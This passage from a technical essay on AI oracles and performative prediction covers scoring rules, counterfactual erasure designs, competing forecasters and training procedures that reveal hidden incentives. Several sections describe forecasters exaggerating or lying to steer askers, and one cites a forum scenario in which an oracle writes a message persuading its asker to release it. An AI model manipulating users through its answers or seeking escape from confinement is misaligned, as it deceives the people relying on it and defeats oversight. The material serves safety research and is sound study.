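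Other experiments suggest that the result of the open conversation wasn't a fluke. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered nearly 20,000 conversations, AI models changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and also led people to give more money to charity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the advantage on policy views at about 5 points but argues there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. One explanation, which Velez and colleagues favour, is that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is less reassuring when the asker has come for a forecast and intends to act on it, because that asker has already chosen to listen.

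*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to the case in which an answer changes later events. Participants could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both always paid $1 more. But in a study of 601 people, more than 40 per cent of those who believed an AI had made the prediction took only the second box, compared with 15.3 per cent when a random device had filled it.

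In a further study, 201 people made the same choice five times and were told after each round what the AI had supposedly predicted. The AI made no real predictions, and always announced "one box" to half of the participants and "both" to the other half. The share of correct predictions still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, because participants changed their behaviour. They saw each prediction only after making the corresponding choice, so earlier predictions influenced how later questions resolved.

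All of the improvement came from the group for whom the prediction was always "both". By the last round, 69.4 per cent of them took both boxes, while only about 49 per cent of the other group took the single box the AI had predicted. The payoffs may explain much of this. When the second box is always empty, people who take only that box get nothing and soon learn to take both for the guaranteed dollar. In the other group, taking both boxes would also have paid $1 more, but people who took one box were already getting $3 and had less reason to change. The experiment can't separate the influence of the prediction itself from the effect of finding the second box empty.

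The explanation makes no difference to an answerer scored on the whole run. A forecaster who knew the final shares would expect a squared-error score of about 0.79 per round in the "both" group and 0.75 in the other, so always predicting "both" would give the higher summed reward. Participants who received that prediction could earn at most $1 a round, while those in the other group earned at least $3.

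## Incentives that remain when each question is scored alone

Per-question reward removes the incentive to influence later questions if each question settles before the asker poses the next. When several questions are open at once, that incentive can remain. In either case, an answerer can still gain by influencing the question it is answering.

### Answers that affect their own resolution

In the earlier example of whether a concert will sell out, suppose the report can be any number from 0 to 1. The chance of a sellout is 0.4 if nobody sees a forecast, and 0.2 + 0.6*r* after a published report of *r*. A report is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. The only self-consistent report is 0.5, the solution to *r* = 0.2 + 0.6*r*.

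If *q* is the chance after publication, the expected score is still 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)², but *q* now depends on *r*. Substituting 0.2 + 0.6*r* for *q* gives

E[score] = 0.75 + 0.2(*r* − 0.5)²

| Report | Chance of selling out | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The accurate report has the lowest expected score. The two highest-scoring reports are each wrong by 20 percentage points, and the forecaster would score equally well by filling the venue or emptying it. The incentive follows the path A₁ → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁.

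A prediction is performative if it can influence what it predicts. Most work on scoring rules assumes that predictions have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when the assumption is dropped. Chan also proposed a class of rules that removes this reward in a setting with audits.

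The sell-out example illustrates a general problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report is optimal when reports have no influence) fails to make a self-consistent report optimal for some performative question, even one with a single self-consistent report. They also showed that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then almost surely no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and self-consistent.

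For the squared-error score, we can calculate the size of the error. Suppose the chance rises by α for each unit added to the report. If the best report lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies

report − resulting chance = α × (report − 0.5)

For example, if α is 0.2 and the self-consistent report is 0.7, the best report is about 0.77, which makes the actual chance about 0.71. The forecaster exaggerates away from 0.5 because extreme chances are easier to predict. Once α exceeds 0.5, the best report is always 0 or 1. For smaller α, the error can reach half of α, which matches the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derived and confirmed in simulations.

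Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the optimal report as close as we like to the event's probability once the report is made, provided we know a limit on the answerer's influence. But any rule that guarantees a close match must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily close match.

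Requiring self-consistent forecasts would not solve the problem either, because some questions have several self-consistent answers. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the squared-error score, 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.91, so an AI limited to these forecasts has no reason to prefer 0.1, which makes a run unlikely. An AI free to report any forecast scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This raises the chance of a run to 0.946 and scores 0.946, while the best forecast at the low end scores about 0.92.

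It is hard to say how harmful such answers could be. *Predicting perverse donors*, a forum post about predictions that change behaviour, names two considerations: how strongly predicting an unusual outcome would help bring it about, and whether the AI could search widely enough to find such an outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest choosing questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

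### Questions that are open at the same time

An answerer under per-question reward can also gain by steering the next question, if the answer to that question affects how the first one resolves. Suppose the organiser first asks whether the season will make a profit, which has a 0.6 chance and won't be known until September. If the forecast is 0.95 or more, the organiser next asks whether the final concert will sell out and publishes the answer, which draws a crowd and raises the chance of a profit to 0.9. After any lower forecast, the organiser asks about the weather instead, and the chance stays at 0.6.

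The only self-consistent first report is 0.6, which earns 0.76. Reporting 0.95 earns 0.9075, although it overstates even the improved chance. The path is

A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → A₂ → W₂ → Y₁ → R₁

To apply the control test to Q₂, we keep the report of 0.95 but make the organiser ask about the weather, as they would have after a report of 0.6. The expected first score falls from 0.9075 to 0.6375, so there is a control incentive on Q₂. This result doesn't depend on the second score, and it holds even if the second forecast is honest.

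The path would remain even if another answerer took the second question, because the crowd responds to the published forecast regardless of who made it. The path disappears if the organiser chooses the second question before seeing the first answer, or if no possible second answer can affect the profit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule of settling each question before asking the next would prevent the problem, but it would mean long waits for long-range forecasts. Someone who asks in January how the year will end could not ask another question until December. A less strict rule would allow further questions while the first is open, but only those whose answers can't affect how the first resolves.

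### The erasure design

The *counterfactual oracle*, the other of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs, is meant to prevent self-fulfilling answers. After the oracle has answered, a random device chooses between two procedures:

- With a small probability *e*, there is an erasure. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
- Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

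The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so the answer can't influence the outcome in those cases. With a proper scoring rule, its best answer is therefore the expected outcome *given an erasure*. For the sell-out question, it reports 0.4, the chance of a sell-out when nobody sees a forecast.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain the design with a separate diagram for each procedure. In the notation used here, and leaving out the arrow from Q₁ to Y₁, the diagrams are

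```
Read mode:     Q₁ - - - > A₁ -----> W₁ -----> Y₁        R₁ (always 0)

Reward mode:   Q₁ - - - > A₁        W₁ -----> Y₁ -----> R₁
                          |                             ^
                          +-----------------------------+
```

In read mode, the answer A₁ affects the world W₁, but no arrows lead into the reward R₁. In reward mode, the reward depends on the answer and the resolution Y₁, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Neither diagram has a directed path from A₁ through W₁ or Y₁ to R₁, so neither admits a control incentive on the world or the resolution.

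The two modes need separate diagrams because a combined one would have to include every arrow that exists in either mode, and so would contain the whole path A₁ → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁. The graphical criterion would then indicate a possible incentive, even though the full path never exists on any one occasion.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in 2017 on a small simulated problem. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If the prediction was public, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that made 6 in an erasure would therefore make 7.8 after a public prediction of 6.

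The network learned only from erasures, so its error fell to zero in those cases but not on public predictions. If all 26 companies are equally likely, a network that has learned the erasure profits perfectly has a mean squared error of about 19 on public predictions. For the company above, a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for giving it. The experiment shows that such a network learns to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. It doesn't show that the design would restrain a more capable system, because this network couldn't work out how investors react.

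The design's drawback is that people read an answer about a world in which they didn't read it. Publishing a sell-out forecast of 0.4 makes the chance 0.44, which is close enough for most purposes, but for the company the gap was 1.8 on a prediction of 6. The asker must also act sensibly when an answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a question about whether a treatment will work is informative only if doctors still try the treatment when they can't see the answer.

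In machine learning terms, an erasure marks an episode as training data. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) emphasises that training episodes are chosen after the oracle answers, in a way it can't predict, so the questions used for training can't differ noticeably from the rest. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the automatic scorer is a physical device that the oracle might still affect. If the oracle can affect it, the reward-mode diagram is missing an arrow.

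Each real erasure leaves a question unanswered, so Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moved the erasures into the oracle's planning. This oracle picks the answer that would score best in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. Its training record contains no blank screens, so Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which gave them as little information about the current question as a blank screen would.

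### Erasure under summed reward

Erasure prevents an answer from influencing its own score, but the answer can still influence the scores of later answers. If people read the first answer, it can affect the second question, and if an erasure then occurs on the second question, the resulting score counts towards the total.

In the earlier two-question example, raising the first report from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the expected first score by 0.04. It also makes the organiser book a hall, which raises the expected second score by 0.2401. Suppose now that each question has an independent erasure with probability *e* and that the answerer maximises the sum of its rewards. The last column shows how the exaggeration changes this total in each case.

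| First answer | Second answer | Probability | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| scored, unread | scored, unread | *e*² | −0.04 |
| scored, unread | read, unscored | *e*(1 − *e*) | −0.04 |
| read, unscored | scored, unread | (1 − *e*)*e* | +0.2401 |
| read, unscored | read, unscored | (1 − *e*)² | 0 |

The expected change is *e*[(1 − *e*) × 0.2401 − 0.04]. The forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating whenever (1 − *e*) × 0.2401 exceeds 0.04, which is true for every *e* below about 0.83, so the asker would have to throw away about five answers in six to make honesty the better policy. If the organiser instead responds smoothly, erasure multiplies the distortion by 1 − *e*, so with *e* = 0.1 the forecaster exaggerates by 0.054 rather than 0.06.

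The incentive would be even stronger if the oracle could tell in advance whether people would read the first answer. It could then exaggerate only when they would, and incur no penalty.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that presented the two designs, raised a more dramatic version of this problem. Suppose the oracle answers every question with a message K that would persuade Alice, the asker, to release it. However often erasures happen, Alice will eventually read K, and the oracle will then get its maximal reward. The reply was that the reward is episodic, so the oracle has no long-term incentive, and the episode ends before Alice reads anything. The commenter asked whether this assumed that the AI would "play nice". The response was that designers choose the reward and can, at least in theory, make it episodic and train the oracle accordingly.

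The reply is correct about the design, but it also means that erasure can't replace per-question reward, because erasure protects the asker only if per-question reward is already in place.

Another commenter described a problem that could remain under episodic reward. An oracle might reason that if it answers with K, similar oracles in the past probably did so too, so one of them may already have escaped and be about to release it. Its answer would be evidence of an earlier escape without causing one. Causal influence diagrams can't represent this motive, because the control test counts only what an answer causes. They are a guide to the behaviour of an oracle that also evaluates its answers only by what they cause.

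### Asking again after an erasure

Someone who loses an oracle's answer will be tempted to ask another oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle's score would then depend on what happens after people read the second oracle's answer.

For the sell-out question, let *e* be 0.1 and suppose the organiser consults a second oracle after an erasure, but never a third. The second oracle reports 0.4. If the organiser publishes that report, the chance of a sell-out becomes 0.44. The first oracle predicts the average outcome after its own erasure, which is 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.436. The first report rises further if more oracles are available, and approaches 0.5 if the organiser keeps asking until an answer survives. Erasure was supposed to avoid this self-fulfilling value.

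Each oracle in this chain accurately predicts a world that contains the next oracle's published answer, and none gains by manipulating anyone. The same thing happens if two organisations put one question to separate oracles with separate random devices, because the public sometimes reads one oracle's answer when the other's is erased. The organisations could avoid this by sharing one device, so that both answers are erased together.

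A commenter on *Oracle paper* proposed making the oracle assume that all its future answers will go unread too, which would allow re-asking. According to the reply, *n* erasures in a row have a probability of only *e*ⁿ and would probably leave Alice behaving very strangely, and all the oracle's answers would then describe that situation. The reply's preferred alternative was to lower *e* and keep the ban on re-asking. A lower *e* makes lost answers rarer, but it leaves fewer scored answers to learn from and, under summed reward, slightly strengthens the incentive to steer.

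### Predictors in competition

A more recent approach keeps the answers public but changes how they are scored. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers an asker who must choose between several actions and wants a forecast of what would follow from each. These forecasts account for the asker's reaction, but they give the forecaster a new way to manipulate the choice.

Suppose the organiser wants a concert to sell out, and the true chance is 0.5 in the park and 0.25 in a hall. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 if the organiser chooses the park and 0.8125 if they choose the hall. The forecaster can get the higher expected score by claiming that the chance in the park is only 0.2, so that the organiser chooses the hall. The lie doesn't lower the score, because nobody finds out what would have happened in the park. Hudson takes the probabilities from earlier work by Othman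 and Sandholm, who proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the asker takes the best action.

Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and giving each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Moving to a more predictable venue then raises everyone's accuracy score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. In the simplest version, the organiser believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each venue. If one forecaster says 0.2 for the park and the other honestly says 0.5, the organiser chooses the park and the liar's expected score is −0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the asker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. A further theorem shows that any symmetric scheme with this property must be zero-sum.

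Hudson also trained neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the training reward them for influencing the asker's choice of action. Networks scored alone became more accurate about whichever action the asker took but less accurate overall, and the asker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the asker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

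The change barely alters the causal influence diagram. A forecast still affects the action, the action still affects the outcome, and the outcome still affects the score, so the graph admits a control incentive. The incentive disappears because two equal effects cancel, and whether they are equal depends on their numerical values.

The same cancellation works across a series of questions. If two equally informed forecasters both answer the second question honestly, each expects a net score of zero whether the question is hard or easy. The score gap in the distortion formula is then zero, so forecasters gain nothing from steering, even under summed reward. Hudson uses this to let an asker narrow down a long list of actions through successive questions, and sets the constant in the scoring rule to zero, which means forecasters also gain nothing just from being asked an extra question.

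This result depends on the forecasters having the same information, as Hudson's theorems assume. Suppose one forecaster will know whether the chance for an outdoor concert is 0.3 or 0.7, while its rival knows only that the average is 0.5. The better-informed forecaster expects to win by 0.04 on that question and to tie on a question about the hall. It therefore has a reason to steer the organiser *towards* the outdoor question, which is the harder one.

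Hudson's theorems also don't cover an audience that reacts directly to the forecast. For the original sell-out question, suppose the organiser publishes the average of two reports, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The first forecaster's expected net score is then

0.4 × [(*r*₂ − 0.5)² − (*r*₁ − 0.5)²]

The forecaster's best report is 0.5 whatever its rival does. Competition restores the self-consistent answer that a lone forecaster would avoid, at least when the audience responds linearly and both forecasters know how it responds.

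### Answers in the form of sets

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (June 2026) argues that an oracle's influence is unavoidable because people consult it in order to act on what it says. The danger is that the oracle may be able to pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it. To remove that choice, the paper asks for a set of probabilities and fixes in advance which set the oracle must report.

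The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted and acted on some part of it. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it. If readers' reactions don't affect the outcome, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

The result is simplest when answers must be intervals, reporting a higher chance never makes the event less likely, and the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to its individual values. The interval then runs from the chance without any answer to the value that repeated asking would eventually reach. For the sell-out question, the values start at 0.4 and rise through 0.44 and 0.464 towards 0.5, so the oracle would report "between 0.4 and 0.5".

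When there are several self-fulfilling values, the smallest set may omit some of them. In the paper's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her chance is 0.4 if she gets no answer, but announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct. The smallest set includes 0.1 but neither of the higher values, because a search that starts at 0.4 moves downwards. A variant that treats all three values alike reports the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information.

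A neural network estimates what would happen after each possible answer, and a fixed search procedure turns those estimates into the reported set. Because the search is fixed, the decision in the diagram is the network's estimates, and a path still runs from them through the reported set, W₁ and Y₁ to the score. The paper therefore requires that training never adjust the estimates based on the search's result.

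That condition matters because most of the estimates are never tested. Only the set that the oracle reports has an outcome, just as only the chosen venue does in Hudson's problem. If the network put the founder's chance without an answer at 0.85 instead of 0.4, the search would move towards 0.9, and nobody would observe what would have happened if the oracle had given no answer. The network's estimate would determine the result even though the search followed its rule exactly.

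The paper proposes its method as an addition to the predictor designed by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in which a separate component selects what to release. The smallest set would give that component a rule for choosing between several self-consistent outputs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' safety argument covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself, so the selection step needs separate justification.

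A reported set can influence the next question just as a single number can. If the organiser books a hall whenever the interval's upper end reaches 0.8, a network trained on its total score has an incentive to inflate the estimates that determine it.

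## Checking what training rewards and testing the trained system

A developer can specify a per-question score and still end up with an answerer that steers future questions. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ describe the specified score, but training adjusts parameters and keeps some versions of a system rather than others. If an answer's effect on later questions can influence which parameters are kept, training can favour steering whatever the weights are.

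Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. The "intuitive episode" is the natural-looking unit after which the developer gives a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update could have depended on anything later. It may be much shorter, but it need not match the intuitive episode. Per-question reward avoids an incentive to steer future questions only if the incentivized episode is a single question.

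### The whole policy as the decision

Suppose the developer tries several versions of the concert forecaster, lets each one forecast a season of its own, and keeps the version with the best average score. The decision is now the choice of a policy, and that policy answers every question:

```
Policy ---+-----------------------------+
          |                             |
          v                             v
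Q₁ -----> A₁ -----> B₂ -----> Q₂ -----> A₂
          |                   |         |
          v                   v         v
          R₁                  Y₂ -----> R₂
```

The drawing leaves out Y₁ and the states of the world. Both answers are ordinary variables here, and both scores are utility nodes because both enter the average. The scorer still marks each answer only against its own resolution. But the path Policy → A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ runs through the second question to a utility node, so the diagram admits a control incentive on Q₂.

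If the organiser books a hall whenever the first forecast is 0.8 or more, an honest version of the system has an expected average score of 0.755 over the two questions. A version that exaggerates its first forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 has an expected average score of about 0.855. The developer will tend to keep the exaggerating version, even though it did worse on the only question that both versions faced.

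The path disappears if every version has to answer the same questions and no answer can affect the outcomes. The exaggerator would then lose by 0.04 on the first question and gain nothing on the others. So a developer who compares versions by their average scores needs to find out whether the versions' own answers led them to different questions.

### Procedures that open or close the path

The table covers the common ways of training or choosing an answerer, assuming each answer gets its own score. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

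| Procedure | What decides which behaviour survives | Path to later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on single questions | the score on each question, taking the question as given | closed |
| Training on a fixed dataset | scores on questions that no answer can change | closed |
| Reinforcement learning over the run | the current score and later ones | open |
| Population-based training | each version's scores on questions it influenced | open |
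| Choosing checkpoints by live performance | each version's scores on questions it influenced | open |
| Choosing checkpoints on one fixed test set | every version's scores on the same questions | closed |

**Gradient steps.** A gradient step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that improves a score. For the organiser who responds smoothly, the slope of the season total is −2(*r* − 0.6) + 0.12, where the 0.12 comes from making the easy question more likely. A step on the first question's score uses only the first term, which is zero at *r* = 0.6. A step on the second score treats the second question as given, so it also leaves out the 0.12. Training on the separate scores therefore settles at the honest report of 0.6, while a method that follows the slope of the whole total settles at 0.66.

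Two training methods can produce different forecasters even when both use the squared-error score on a single question. In the sell-out example, the only self-consistent report is 0.5. A supervised gradient step moves the report towards what happened, as if the report had no influence on the outcome. Reports below 0.5 therefore drift up and reports above 0.5 drift down, so training settles at 0.5. A reward-based method tries different reports and reinforces those that scored well, so it moves away from 0.5, which has the lowest expected score of any report.

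**With a fixed dataset**, the questions and correct answers exist before training begins. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that a system trained on independently generated labels keeps acting after deployment as if its answers don't affect the outcome, even if they do. But a dataset can reflect an earlier selection. If the developer collects old seasons, keeps those with the best totals and trains a new forecaster to imitate them, the training data will include the exaggerated April forecasts.

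Carlsmith gives a subtler example. A language model learns by predicting the next token (roughly, a word) of existing text, and a developer might call each prediction an episode. But in the usual architecture, the computation at one position also feeds into predictions at later positions, so training rewards the model for preparing for those predictions. This is preparation rather than steering, because the text is fixed and the model can't change which words come next. Still, the incentivized episode is longer than the single prediction the developer had in mind.

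**Reinforcement learning over the run** deliberately opens the path from a response through later questions to reward. *Poly-EPO* (2026), on training language models to reason, compares the usual discounted sum of rewards with an objective that is common when a program can check the answers. That objective is the expected reward for a single response to a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution, which no response can affect.

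Giving every step its own score doesn't turn one objective into the other. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive a reward for each step, and finds that the best behaviour depends on an action's cumulative value, not on its step score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. To learn the real weights, the developer has to find the number in the training code that multiplies the update on each answer, and check which later scores go into it.

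**Population-based training** runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Suppose there are ten forecasters, each in its own town, and one exaggerates to 0.8. If luck played no part, copying would make all ten exaggerate within five rounds, with the number rising from one to two, four, six, eight and then ten. Between rounds, gradient steps on single questions pull each forecaster back towards 0.6, so the outcome depends on how often the copying happens.

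**Choosing checkpoints by live performance** is a single round of the same process, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rule it out for their predictor. How much steering it selects for depends on how easily the gain from steering can be distinguished from chance. In the threshold example, a developer would need about 21 seasons with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the honest version and the exaggerator. With the smooth organiser, the gain is only 0.0036 a season, and the same comparison would take about 44,000 seasons. A developer who keeps whichever checkpoint has the higher average doesn't need a significant difference, so even a tiny gain makes the exaggerator more likely to be chosen, though luck matters far more when there is little data.

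Carlsmith mentions a looser version of this, in which researchers try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work. He expects such outer loops to be weak compared with gradient descent. That seems right for small distortions, but 21 seasons is not much data for a commercial service.

### Which algorithms optimise across episodes

A training procedure can use only the current question and still favour answers that help with later ones. In a comment on Wei Dai's post about counterfactual oracles, Ofer described a simple algorithm that, after each episode, leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded and completely randomises its parameters if it failed. No step refers to the future, but after enough episodes the algorithm should end up with a model that succeeds in every later one, if such a model exists.

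For example, suppose one random draw in ten produces a forecaster that steers towards easy questions and fails on 1 per cent of them, while the other draws produce forecasters that fail on half of their questions. A steering forecaster then lasts for 100 questions on average, and the others last for two. In the long run, steering forecasters answer about 85 per cent of the questions.

Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should behave differently, because the gradient for one episode leads away from parameters that sacrifice reward in that episode for reward in later ones. Ofer agreed that the argument didn't apply to common algorithms, but thought it still applied to evolutionary ones. Wei Dai then asked how to tell which algorithms are episodic without simulating them. Paul Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce a policy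 if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. Ofer's algorithm clearly is, since only such policies last. Christiano saw no mechanism that would produce this effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, and said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward per episode.

Carlsmith asked several researchers about the same point and still had a doubt. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. On a day when it inherits 10 points, its reward is better than expected. Wouldn't an update that reinforces better-than-expected results also reinforce the policy that led to that day?

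For the basic policy gradient method, the answer is no, on average. The update multiplies the reward by a term for how to change the parameters to make today's action more likely, and this term averages to zero over the actions the policy might take. The inherited 10 points don't depend on today's action, so they reinforce whichever action the agent takes, and these effects cancel out over many days. Only the part of the reward that depends on today's action changes the policy in the long run. Other algorithms lack this property, as an experiment with Q-learning showed.

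Evan Hubinger raised a different possibility in the same comments. Even if training rewards nothing beyond the episode, a model that cares about later episodes might be simpler or easier for training to find. An agent with a discount factor inside an episode might keep applying it past the boundary. Wei Dai thought gradient descent would remove this tendency, since some parameters presumably control how far ahead the model looks, and caring about later episodes reduces reward now. Hubinger answered that current algorithms have no discount factor *between* episodes for gradient descent to reduce, and they did not settle the matter. The size of the lost reward matters here, because a forecaster that always adds 0.06 loses only 0.0036 on each question, and one that adds a well-chosen suggestion to an honest forecast may lose nothing. Gradient steps on single questions would correct the exaggeration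 slowly and might never correct the suggestion.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced a vocabulary for the gap between a score and what a learner does about it. The phrase in their title refers to a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, for example when a news recommender drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They distinguish three properties of an incentive:

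- It is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

Krueger and colleagues say that the work of Everitt, Ortega and colleagues on causal influence diagrams deals with whether an incentive is present. They add that in practice developers often hide incentives without removing them. In supervised learning, for example, a model could improve its test score by memorising the test answers, and developers hide this incentive by keeping the answers out of training.

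A change to the training procedure can reveal an incentive that has been hidden for years, even if the score stays the same. Someone who adds a round of checkpoint selection to speed up training may not think of this as changing the objective.

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals, because it is too limited, has too little data or is unlucky. This makes it hard to tell from a complicated system's behavior which incentives its training reveals. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

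### The experiments of 2020

The supervised test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the squared error on one number but makes the other perfectly predictable a step later. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

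Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the test, but they often failed when population-based training with large populations ran on top of it, even though the loss function was the same.

The other unit test is a repeated dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
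| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current step's reward by 0.5 and reduces the next step's reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which in theory removes any incentive to increase the next step's reward. Defecting is therefore the intended behaviour and passes the test.

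REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, passed on its own, as expected from the cancelling argument. With population-based training on top, agents often cooperated, especially when the population was large (sizes were 10, 100 or 1,000 learners) and the copying frequent. Some failures occurred even when the algorithm copied learners after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the selection also picks up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is receiving the benefit. In a control experiment, they replaced the population with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward of the last few steps. This loop produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step.

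Q-learning produced the strangest result, because it had no outer loop. The agent's estimate for each action was a running average of the reward that had followed it, and the agent explored at random 10 per cent of the time. Even with a discount factor of zero, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the five runs the paper shows in detail, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs overall. Runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000 gave the same pattern.

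The averages explain how this can happen. An agent that mostly cooperates usually cooperates after having cooperated, so its average for cooperating stays close to 0. If its average for defecting rises above that, the agent starts to defect repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time after the first, and its average for defecting falls again. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. In the other runs, the average for defecting settled at about −0.45 and the average for cooperating at about −0.92.

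But the researchers got this result only by giving the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and starting it in a state of cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would go wrong on its own.

The last experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted which article a reader would click. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that showing a reader an article on a topic increased their interest in it, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. They trained 20 networks, with and without population-based selection for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated this 20 times.

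With selection, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. Some of this would follow from better predictions alone, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Selection caused more change than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could use the incentive, in which case tests on weak models would be misleading. The results also depended on settings in which readers' decisions to leave or stay came faster than changes in their interests.

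### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotates them among the copies so that each learner leaves a copy before it can benefit from what it did there. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

The effect can be seen with two towns and two forecasters. One forecaster exaggerates to 0.8, the other honestly reports 0.6, and they swap towns after the first concert. The exaggerator scores 0.72 and then gets the hard question that the honest forecaster left behind, for a total of 1.47. The honest forecaster scores 0.76 and then gets the easy question about the hall, for a total of 1.7501. Selection therefore favours honesty by 0.28, whereas it favoured exaggeration by 0.20 without the swap.

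In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. With only ten learners and copying after every step, though, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In every run, context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

In the news simulation, swapping had no clear effect on how far or how fast readers changed. The researchers attribute this to the copies becoming different over time, so that the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder. Real askers differ from the start, so the news simulation is the most relevant of the three experiments for anyone who wants to use the method on a deployed answerer.

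### Language models

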